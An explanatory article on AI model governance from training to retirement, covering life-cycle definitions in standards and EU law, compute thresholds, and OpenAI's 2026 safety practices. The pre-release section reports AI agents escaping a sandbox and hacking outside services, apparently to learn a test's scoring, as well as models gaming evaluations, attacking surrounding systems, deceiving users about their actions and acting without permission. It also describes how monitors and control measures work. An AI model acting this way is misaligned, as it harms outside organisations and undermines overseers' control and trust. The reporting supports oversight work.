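# Governing AI models from training to retirement, and AI safety as a global public good

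## AI models, their life cycle and why their safety crosses borders

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question or a photograph, into an output, such as an answer or a caption. Governing AI models involves the rules, tests and other checks that companies and governments apply during a model's life cycle, which runs from the collection of training data until the model's maker withdraws it. Some scientists and policy researchers also argue that AI safety is a global public good, roughly a benefit that reaches every country no matter who pays for it. Making AI safe would require measures at each stage of the life cycle, and the public-good argument is one explanation for why companies and countries, each acting alone, supply too few of them.

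### Models, weights and systems

The models that matter most here are general-purpose, so a single model may translate a letter, write software and describe an image. Programmers set up such a model as a neural network that learns from examples, rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. The network consists of many simple processing units in layers, and the strength of each connection between two units is a number called a weight. In training, the network produces an output for an example, and an algorithm measures how far the output misses the target and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After a very large number of such steps, the early layers of an image model may respond to edges and simple shapes and the deeper layers to faces or objects, though nobody programmed them to do so.

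The finished weights are stored in a file. Anyone with that file, code to run it and enough computing power can use the model, and a copy works exactly as well as the original. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes the inner workings of models as still poorly understood. Developers therefore find out what a model can do mostly by testing it.

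People usually use an AI model as part of a system, which joins one or more models to other software. In Bengio and colleagues' example, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and software that processes content. A system may also contain a filter that blocks harmful requests or answers. If it contains software that lets the model plan, use tools and act over many steps, it is usually called an AI agent. The distinction between model and system matters for safety because each can contain protections. A developer can train a model to decline requests for help with a weapon, and that tendency is stored in the model's weights. But a person who obtains only the weights doesn't get the filter, which is separate software.

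### What "AI safety" covers

AI safety here means preventing accidents, misuse and loss of control. In an accident, the system fails at something its user wanted, for instance by giving wrong medical advice or writing faulty code. In misuse, the system may work perfectly well, but a person uses it for fraud, intrusion into computer networks or work on a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues class loss of control as a malfunction and define it as one or more systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. It deserves its own name because people can usually end an ordinary malfunction by switching the system off, but can no longer do so after losing control.

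Some authors define AI safety more broadly. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) includes systemic bias, privacy violations, and longer-term risks to human agency and social stability. At an international summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, urged governments to adopt an "expansive definition of safety" because a narrow, technical one would miss many harms. Bengio and colleagues, by contrast, narrowed their scope. The 2025 edition of their report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, but the 2026 edition leaves these to other assessments, including one by a United Nations scientific panel, and concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capability.

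The choice of definition affects the argument about borders. A biased hiring program does its damage mainly where employers use it, and a national court or regulator can often deal with it, whereas no single regulator can deal with a new pathogen. Evidence that accidents, misuse and loss of control can cross borders therefore does not automatically apply to bias. In practice the two camps are closer than their definitions suggest, because testing before release and clearer accountability for developers would probably help against many different harms, as the Ada Lovelace Institute points out.

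### One model from training to retirement

Suppose a company sets out to build a frontier model, a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. The company and its contractors, some perhaps in other countries, first collect text, images and code, remove duplicates and label examples. No model exists yet, so this stage can harm only the people whose private details or copyrighted work end up in the collection. But the choice of data also affects strangers much later. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which removing harmful material from the training data worked ten times better against later malicious retraining than defences added after training, though it may also remove some of the model's useful abilities.

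The developer then pre-trains the model by running the training procedure on billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a broad range of information but is not yet fit for any particular use. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The model's weights are valuable and easy to copy, and the company sometimes keeps them on machines rented from another firm. At this stage, the model can hardly hurt anyone outside the company unless someone steals the weights.

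The company then trains the model further. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as radiological images for a model meant to assist doctors. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's outputs, and the training procedure makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score may come from people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of whether the answer is right. Developers also use these methods to make a model decline dangerous requests. Because further training needs less computing power than pre-training, others who get hold of the weights can train the refusals away without the resources needed to build the model.

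Between rounds of training, the company evaluates the model by systematically testing for capabilities, weaknesses and likely effects. Some tests are fixed sets of questions. In others, known as red-teaming, people search for inputs that produce bad behaviour. The results can change a release. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The company still holds the weights at this point, and a testing mistake harms people only later, when they rely on a model that passed. Such mistakes have become harder to avoid. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test, so evaluators can miss a dangerous ability.

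Next, the company may use the model for its own programming or research, whether or not it later releases the model to the public. This is called internal deployment, and Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders know little about it. The most obvious risk is to the company, such as damage to its code and records. But an agent with an internet connection can also reach other people's computers. Developers can reduce that danger by confining the agent to a "sandbox", an environment that limits which files and networks it can access.

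One way to release the model is to run it on the company's own servers. People use it through a website or app, and other firms' programs send it requests through an application programming interface (API), but the weights never leave the company's machines. The model can now harm users in any country where the service is offered, as well as people who never used it, such as the target of a scam. The company still has a good deal of control, because it can log requests, filter answers, cut off an abusive customer and install a correction for all users at once.

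An open-weight release lets anyone download the model's weights. A clinic can then run the model on its own computers without sending patient records to another firm, and a small team can adapt it to a minority language that the developer neglected. The company gives up the power to monitor use or correct the model. Websites that host the weights can delete them, which stops many casual users, but a determined user will find another copy, and nobody can make people who hold copies install a fix. Bengio and colleagues therefore call open-weight release irreversible. A malicious user can target anyone, and investigators will find the misuse harder to trace than if the model ran on a company's servers.

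Retirement is the planned end of a model's availability. In Anthropic's public list, *Model deprecations*, an active model has full support and a legacy model gets no more updates. A deprecated model is closed to new customers and has a retirement date, and requests to a retired model fail. The notice can be short. For example, Anthropic deprecated Claude Sonnet 4 on 14 April 2026 and retired it on 15 June. Retirement can also be partial. OpenAI set 14 October 2026 as the date for removing GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT but kept it available to developers through the API, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex*. The company pointed users to newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. By 24 November it had also set a retirement date for GPT-5.6, and Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, described users who thought the replacement was worse.

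Retiring a model mostly hurts people who had built work or habits around it. The developer can keep the weights after the service ends. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports that Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. A thief could therefore still steal a retired model. A developer cannot fully retire an open-weight model, because other people's copies keep working.

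### Why the risk crosses borders

At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week when Bengio and colleagues published their assessment in February 2026. More than half the population used them in some countries, but probably less than a tenth did in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Still, a company in one country commonly serves the same model to users in many others. A flaw that the company's tests missed can reach all of them on the same day, and the authorities in most of those countries had no part in the decision to release the model. Repairs reach the same users. Blomquist and colleagues make the broader point that safety measures in general protect people beyond the jurisdiction that introduced them.

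Barring foreign AI services would do little to stop model weights, which cross borders as easily as any other file. DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and Meta and OpenAI in the United States have all published the weights of capable models. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models are less than one year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. If that lag holds, an ability that a few companies offer under supervision this year will be available for download next year, with safeguards that a skilled user can remove. The estimate is rough because benchmark scores often overstate how useful a model is in practice, so the lag on real tasks could be longer or shorter.

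Stealing a model's weights would have the same effect as publishing them. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025. But they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-equipped attackers, and they expect some necessary protections, such as secure hardware supply chains, to take years. Stolen weights could well be more dangerous than published ones, since closed models are on average more capable and a thief has no reputation or customers to lose.

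Developers can copy part of a model's ability even without its weights, through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. A student cannot advance the frontier, because it needs a teacher that already exists. But a company that sells access to its model worldwide also gives its customers some ability to imitate it.

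Some harms from an AI model would cross borders even if the model never left its building. An infectious agent designed with AI assistance would travel with the people who carried it, and malicious software spreads through international networks. A system that its developers could no longer control could also act across borders if it could operate over the internet. In a statement that appears in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, scientists at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Venice in September 2024 warned that loss of control or malicious use could lead to "catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity". Epidemics and computer viruses have shown that such harms spread once they start, but whether AI will cause one on a catastrophic scale is much less certain. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on risks from future capabilities comes from modelling,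 laboratory studies and theory.

Blomquist and colleagues observe that many safety problems appear first at a local or regional level, for instance in the reliability of infrastructure, and that nuclear, aviation and food safety all grew out of national or regional rules. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the United States improved its own safety practice first, and the lessons informed international standards only later. If a hospital's diagnostic software fails, it may injure patients there without affecting any other country. The case for treating AI safety as an international matter is strongest for frontier models, which have users around the world and could do large-scale damage, and much weaker for a specialised system that one institution runs for itself.

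## Where a model's life begins and ends: definitions in standards and law

A rule that applies "throughout the life cycle" of an AI model covers only the stages included in the definition of that life cycle. If the cycle starts with planning, the rule covers the choice of training data, but if it starts at release, a company can train a model and use it internally for months before the rule applies. Standards bodies, the United Nations and the European Union set different boundaries, partly because most of them define the life cycle of a system, while the EU's guidelines define the life cycle of a model.

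### The main definitions, stage by stage

ISO and IEC, two international bodies, jointly publish voluntary technical standards. Their *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989) describes an AI system's life as starting at inception and ending at retirement. *AI system life cycle processes* (ISO/IEC 5338, 2023) covers the work organisations do during that life cycle, such as managing risk or preparing data. ISO/IEC 8183 (2023) follows the data through ten stages, the last two of which are decommissioning the data and decommissioning the system. Separating these stages seems sensible, since a company may have to delete personal records while the system that learned from them stays in use.

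The UN General Assembly listed eleven life-cycle stages in resolution 78/265 of March 2024, from "pre-design" to decommissioning. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how the Commission interprets the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI. These documents don't use the same set of stages, so the table matches their stages by meaning.

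| Point in the life | ISO/IEC 22989 (system) | ISO/IEC 8183 (data) | UN General Assembly 78/265 (system) | European Commission guidelines (model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Inception | Idea conception, business requirements, data planning | Pre-design, design | Before the life cycle |
| Data collection | Design and development | Data acquisition, data preparation | Development | Before the life cycle |
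| Training | Design and development | Building a model | Development | Life cycle starts with the large pre-training run |
| Testing | Verification and validation | No separate stage | Evaluation, testing | Within the life cycle |
| Release | Deployment | System deployment | Deployment, sale, procurement | Placing on the market |
| Use | Operation and monitoring, continuous validation | System operation | Use, operation | Within the life cycle, including the provider's updates |
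| End | Retirement | Data decommissioning, system decommissioning | Decommissioning | No event named |

The UN list is the broadest. It includes sale and procurement, so it covers buyers as well as developers, but it applies only to non-military AI. A separate General Assembly resolution on military AI affirms that international law applies at every stage of the life cycle, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Grabowska (2025) points out that resolution 78/265 defines only the AI systems it covers, not AI itself.

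The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) use lists of stages similar to ISO/IEC's. Both run from planning and data collection to operation and monitoring. The OECD's 2024 version also has a final phase for retirement. The life-cycle diagram in NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework has no such phase, although the framework elsewhere recommends planning for safe decommissioning. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a treaty that opened for signature in September 2024, applies to "activities within the lifecycle" of AI systems, but its articles do not list the stages.

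The Commission's guidelines are the vaguest about when the cycle ends, extending a model's life through its "development, market availability, and use". For a model that runs only on its developer's servers, all three end when the developer switches it off and stops work on it. On a literal reading, an open-weight model's life may never end, because other people can keep using their copies.

### Models, systems and families

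The AI Act has separate rules for models and systems, whose lives can start years apart and in different companies. A developer might pre-train a model in 2025, and another firm might build it into a tool for sorting job applications in 2027. A system can also outlive its model, as ChatGPT does whenever OpenAI replaces one GPT model with another.

A model family is a series of models that a company releases under one brand name, such as Anthropic's Claude. The models may differ in size, age and training. When Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4, it continued to offer other Claude models. In the EU, a company must draw up technical documentation for each model it places on the market, but it can write one copyright policy for the whole family and reuse some safety measures. A test result for one model is weak evidence about another in the same family, particularly if the company trained the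 second from scratch.

### What changes with the starting point

Under the AI Act, a company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model in the EU for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Uploading the model to a public website or providing access through an API counts. A safety duty that began only at that point would not apply during training, when someone could steal the weights, or during months of internal use.

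The European Commission sets the start of a model's life earlier, at the beginning of the "large pre-training run", the main run that builds the model's general abilities. Smaller experiments may come before it. The early start matters most for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale risks of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic. Because developers reserve computing power in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the training total before the run starts. If they expect to pass 10²⁵ FLOP, they must notify the Commission within two weeks, which may be long before training ends. Their duties to assess risks and protect the model against theft cover the whole life cycle.

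When a model's life is defined as starting with the large training run, planning and data collection fall outside it. Some duties still apply to these earlier stages, because a provider must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Some models fall outside the Act even though the life cycle starts early. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and a "provider" is someone who places a model on the market. A company that trained a powerful model and kept it to itself might therefore owe none of these duties. The Commission's guidelines narrow this gap by treating internal use as placing on the market if the model is used in processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU.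 A bank that built a model to decide on loans would probably meet that test. An AI company whose model only helps its staff design the next model is a harder case, since a court could see that work as essential to a later product or as mere research. The guidelines wouldn't bind the court, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with authority.

### One name, new weights every month

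If a developer retrains a model every month and keeps offering it under the same name, after a year its abilities and refusals may differ considerably from those that the first testers examined. The European Commission would still treat it as the same model, whatever its name, as long as the changes build on the same large pre-training run and are made by the developer or someone working for it. If the developer carried out a new large pre-training run, the result would be a new model, even under the old name.

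Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) compares the draft guidelines with the final ones. It interprets the final text to mean that the original provider's later development is "never a new model", because the threshold for a new model applies only to other companies. The provider must still keep its documentation current, and for a model with systemic risk it must assess the risks continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. If every monthly update counted as a new model, the provider would have to start its paperwork again each time and might delay useful repairs.

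The rule may help companies with older models more than the EU intended. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 comply with the Act, and the Commission applies that period to the model's entire life cycle. This seems to let a developer spend the two years making an old model much more capable without losing the extra time. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) considers whether changes made after August 2025 might end the benefit, and finds only a partial answer in the guidelines.

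The amount of retraining by a model's original developer doesn't affect whether the EU counts the model as new, but the EU uses nearly the opposite rule for high-risk systems, such as hiring software. Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the duties for these systems to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the duties will apply to systems already in service on those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

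### Fine-tuning and the one-third test

The European Commission treats a company that changes another company's model as the provider of a new model if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Because this is hard to judge in advance, the Commission added a simple indicator, under which the company becomes a provider if the modification uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original.

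Take an open-weight language model with 70 billion parameters, which are roughly its weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that such models process. The guidelines contain a common approximation for many models of this type:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

This gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and one third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴. If a group of hospitals fine-tunes all of the model's weights on 1 billion tokens of medical text, it uses 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is 1/5,000 of the amount that would make it a provider. Both calculations use the same number of parameters, so only the amount of text matters, and the hospitals would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens to become a provider.

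The threshold falls sharply if the modifier can neither find out nor estimate the original figure. For a general-purpose model without systemic risk, it becomes one third of 10²³ FLOP, the level above which the Commission usually regards a model that generates language as general-purpose. In the hospitals' case, that is about 80 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold becomes one third of 10²⁵ FLOP. Customers who modify a model may therefore face a lower threshold if its developer doesn't disclose how much computing power it used.

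Using a fraction rather than a fixed amount makes sense for treating large and small models alike, because fine-tuning on the same data takes more compute on a larger model. But compute measures effort, and a small effort can have a large effect. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), an article on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, describes institutions that quickly and materially changed the capabilities of open-weight models without a particularly large data set or anything near one third of the original compute. Removing a model's refusals also takes little compute, and it may matter more for safety than years of added medical knowledge.

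The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats modifiers as providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than one third of the original model's training compute. The Commission could argue that one third is only an indicator and that the test is whether the change is significant, but the FAQ's wording is less flexible. The Commission wants to spare the many small developers who adapt existing models, and it expects few modifications to reach the threshold for now. A modifier who reaches it has to document only the modification and the new training data, unless the original model carries systemic risk. In that case, the modifier must also assess and reduce that risk.

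### Distilled models

A distilled student model may closely resemble its teacher without containing any of the teacher's weights. A rival that trains the student from scratch and places it on the market is the provider of a new model, so the one-third test isn't needed.

When a provider works out whether a student model passes the 10²⁵ threshold, the European Commission lets it leave out the compute used to train the teacher. The provider must count the compute used to generate training examples that aren't publicly accessible, including examples it later discarded. Generating examples usually takes far less compute than training the teacher, so a student could come close to the capabilities of a teacher well above the threshold while its own count stays far below it. The Commission can still designate such a model as one with systemic risk based on its capabilities or impact, but only after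 someone notices what it can do.

Many developers instead start from an existing open-weight model and fine-tune it on a stronger model's answers. The one-third test then applies again, with the open-weight model as the original. Since distillation can need very few examples, the fine-tuning would probably use a tiny fraction of the original compute. The resulting model could be more capable than the original, yet by the compute indicator alone, its developer would not count as a new provider.

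A company may also distil its own large model into a smaller, cheaper one. The Commission cites distillation as one reason why it is hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, and why it chose a broad concept of "model". Under that concept, the small model could belong to the large one's life cycle, although a customer comparing the two would probably call them different models.

### An agent with new tools

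An AI agent can change substantially while its weights stay the same. A company might use an agent to answer employees' questions about holidays and expenses, then connect it to the recruitment database and ask it to rank applicants. Under a definition based on weights or training compute, the model is unchanged, but the system has a new use. Mayer Brown report that the Commission's draft guidance classes a tool that ranks and filters candidates as high-risk if its scores are the main basis for the decision.

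The European Commission says in its published answers to companies that an agent is typically a system that contains a general-purpose model. It also says that, for most systems, later changes have no legal effect in principle. But a high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" may need a new conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the legal requirements before it is sold or used. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, warns that repurposing can also make an ordinary system high-risk, so operators should work out beforehand which changes would bring new duties.

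The Commission can also consider a model's autonomy and its use of tools when deciding whether to designate it as a model with systemic risk. But the model's provider may never learn which databases or payment accounts a customer has connected to it. Whoever runs the agent is usually the first to know, and is often the only party able to test the model with those connections before using it.

### Stages or a loop

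Critics of life-cycle definitions object that a list of stages misdescribes how companies build AI. Developers go back and forth between training and testing, release a version, collect reports of its failures and train again. CERRE takes frequent change as the starting point of its analysis, and even the Commission concedes that modern methods make it hard to separate one model's life from another's. The objection matters in practice because, if an authority requires a safety check only at a stage called "testing", a company can pass it once and then change the model many times.

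The standards, however, allow a system to go through stages more than once. ISO/IEC 22989 includes continuous validation alongside operation. ISO/IEC's standard on processes includes monitoring for a decline in a system's performance and for the need to retrain it. An organisation that finds such a decline can return to training and verification without treating the result as a new system. The OECD likewise notes that its phases often repeat and need not happen in order. Companies can still use the stage names to identify which work they have to redo.

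This reply covers the order of the stages but not how large a change must be before anyone has to repeat them. A company can detect gradual decay by measuring error rates at intervals, but a new tool or a removed safeguard can suddenly make a system more dangerous while its accuracy stays the same. A company could also list in advance the events that require a fresh evaluation, such as a jump in measured capability, access to a new class of tools or a change in who can use the model. None of these depends on computing power. The ISO/IEC standards are voluntary, and EU law requires continuous assessment only from providers of models with systemic risk, so for most smaller general-purpose models an update obliges the provider to revise its documents but not to repeat its safety tests.

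## Governance before release: training, testing and internal use

An AI model can harm outsiders before its developer releases it. In July 2026, AI agents broke out of their sandbox while OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could exploit software flaws. The agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the breach to an unreleased model, so safety duties that began at release would have come too late.

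Anthropic and Meta have also revealed that their models, like OpenAI's, accessed real organisations during evaluations, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, some of them as early as April.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. On 20 September, a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, although OpenAI announced this only on 23 October.

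OpenAI spent part of the 11-day pause testing its own defences by having teams of agents try to escape from the research environment. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed them before it restarted training. A wider review of its agents' activity showed that the July attack wasn't an isolated case, and has led the company to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity.

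### Before the training run

The first checkpoint is the notification the EU requires for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A compute threshold works at this point because the model doesn't exist yet and can't be tested. The developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the European Commission decides. A developer that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

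California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European one. Crossing it brings the developer under the law but doesn't trigger a notification. By the Commission's approximation, training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion, or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. California also counts the computing power for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the same model could still exceed California's threshold.

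Compute is a crude measure of danger, as distilled models show, and OpenAI has proposed another one. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want shared limits on capability, with companies proving that they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass one. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they would base the limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, together with other evaluations. The formula is:

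perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A model that always gives that token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it one half has a perplexity of 2, so lower is better.

Perplexity has the advantage of measuring the model itself instead of the effort that went into it. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. This gap is serious because many of the abilities that worried OpenAI in 2026 came from training done after a model has learned to predict text. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, which come from its internal code.

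Unlike either measure, a risk assessment before a training run is meant to identify which dangers the developer should prepare for. The developer considers what the model will probably be able to do, what tools it will have and how well the company can contain it. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if there is a plausible and measurable path from it to severe harm, and if that harm would be new compared with what existing tools allow and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI tracks three areas on this basis: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself.

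"Severe harm" here means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The attack on Hugging Face was presumably far below that level, yet it stopped OpenAI's main training work for two weeks. A developer that planned only for catastrophes could easily overlook smaller failures that reveal a weakness in its controls. If the assessment is bad, the developer can at this stage simply decide on its own to postpone the run, give the model fewer tools or build better containment first.

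### How a capability threshold works

Once training starts, the developer can measure the model's abilities directly. To set a capability threshold, the developer describes a dangerous ability in advance and states which safeguards a model with that ability would need. It then tests the model during training, and if the model has the ability, the developer must decide whether its safeguards are good enough to continue. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares company policies, which provide for tests during training as well as before and after deployment. The policies also set conditions for halting development if safeguards fall short, though Anthropic has since weakened its own pledge to pause.

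OpenAI has two thresholds in each area, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if, for example, it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. It is Critical if, without a person guiding each step, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. A High model needs safeguards against misuse before release, while a Critical model needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

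GPT-6 Astra was the first model to pass the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal tests and expert assessments. It imposed stricter controls without waiting for certainty and paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet them.

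OpenAI then gathered more evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. A perfect score can mean that a model saw the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also watched Astra find unknown weaknesses in a well-protected browser and operating system and combine them into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model met the threshold.

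The required safeguards had to protect against both malicious users and models that act without permission. To guard against malicious users, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests for harmful help. In a set of attempts to get around its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of such requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still got through, and separate filters and the staff who look for abuse would have to catch these. To check for unauthorized actions, OpenAI used some of the hardest tasks from the July test to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its job. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra did not try in any.

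OpenAI concluded that these protections were sufficient and released Astra on 3 September, at first limiting its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company warned the safeguards might also block legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. OpenAI also rated GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit flaws, as Critical and released it in November to vetted customers only, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

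It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own framework. The framework required the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had defined the threshold long before Astra but had not specified those safeguards. In August it paused part of the work on Astra and continued the rest under stricter controls, which on a strict reading was not a halt. OpenAI could reply that on 7 August it had only failed to rule out the Critical level, and that it had specified the safeguards by the time it confirmed the level. Even on this reading, the company worked out what safeguards a Critical model needed when it already had one and was preparing to sell access to it. A threshold is much more useful if the developer specifies the required safeguards before any model approaches it.

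### Securing the weights and using the model inside the company

Tests during training don't help if someone steals the weights in the meantime. At this checkpoint, the developer must work out which attackers its security could withstand, from a dishonest employee to a foreign intelligence service. OpenAI requires stronger security for models at the High level in any of its three areas, even during development. For Astra, OpenAI added encryption and other protection for the weights, isolated the test environments and restricted access to networks and tools. It also planned to recommend security controls to the outside organisations running high-risk tests.

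A model with strong hacking skills makes this problem harder because thieves have more reason to want it and because it could itself attack the company from inside. OpenAI's framework lists the company's own infrastructure among the possible targets of a Critical cyber model. If the controls aren't good enough, the developer has to stop the work that depends on them, as OpenAI did with parts of its research in August.

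Internal deployment is the next step, and it gives the model access it never had in a sandbox. At OpenAI, this can include the wider internet and the company's internal messages, code and infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. A mistake at this stage can also send private information to the wrong place.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's progress into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it advances. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring, because it isn't yet sure how the model behaves. It has also cut frontier training off from the live internet. As the model gains access to more systems, isolation becomes less practical, and the company depends more on alignment, or training the model to act as people intend.

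Monitoring has to work at every stage, but before July OpenAI concentrated on internal deployments and the largest training runs, and didn't monitor every run in which models used tools. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's new system. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious warning is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity.

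An agent could therefore keep working for as long as an hour after the system first detects a problem. By November, OpenAI had a control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, so most of the remaining delay comes from deciding whether to give the order. OpenAI also estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored models use, which could tempt a smaller developer to monitor only part of its work.

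### The release decision

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommends which protections the model needs. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. If a model fails this review, the developer can add safeguards, restrict access, retrain the model or decide not to release it.

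GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example of a model that failed internal tests. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but cancelled the release. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* includes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and didn't always tell users honestly what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI hoped to train future models from the same base, so it lost some time and revenue but kept most of its investment.

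OpenAI had separate reasons for the cancellation and the September pause. It cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved in tests, and it paused training because a different model had reached the internet. Altman described the cancellation as a normal product decision about a model that wouldn't have been good for users. If he was right, the cancellation is weak evidence that OpenAI would hold back a model that customers wanted and that was dangerous only to other people. The pause is better evidence, since the company gave up training time when no customer had complained.

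### Safety cases for training runs

Under a capability threshold, a developer can continue a training run unless a test shows that something is wrong. OpenAI proposed on 28 September that developers should instead need structured safety documentation to continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* sets a full safety case as the eventual goal. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them.

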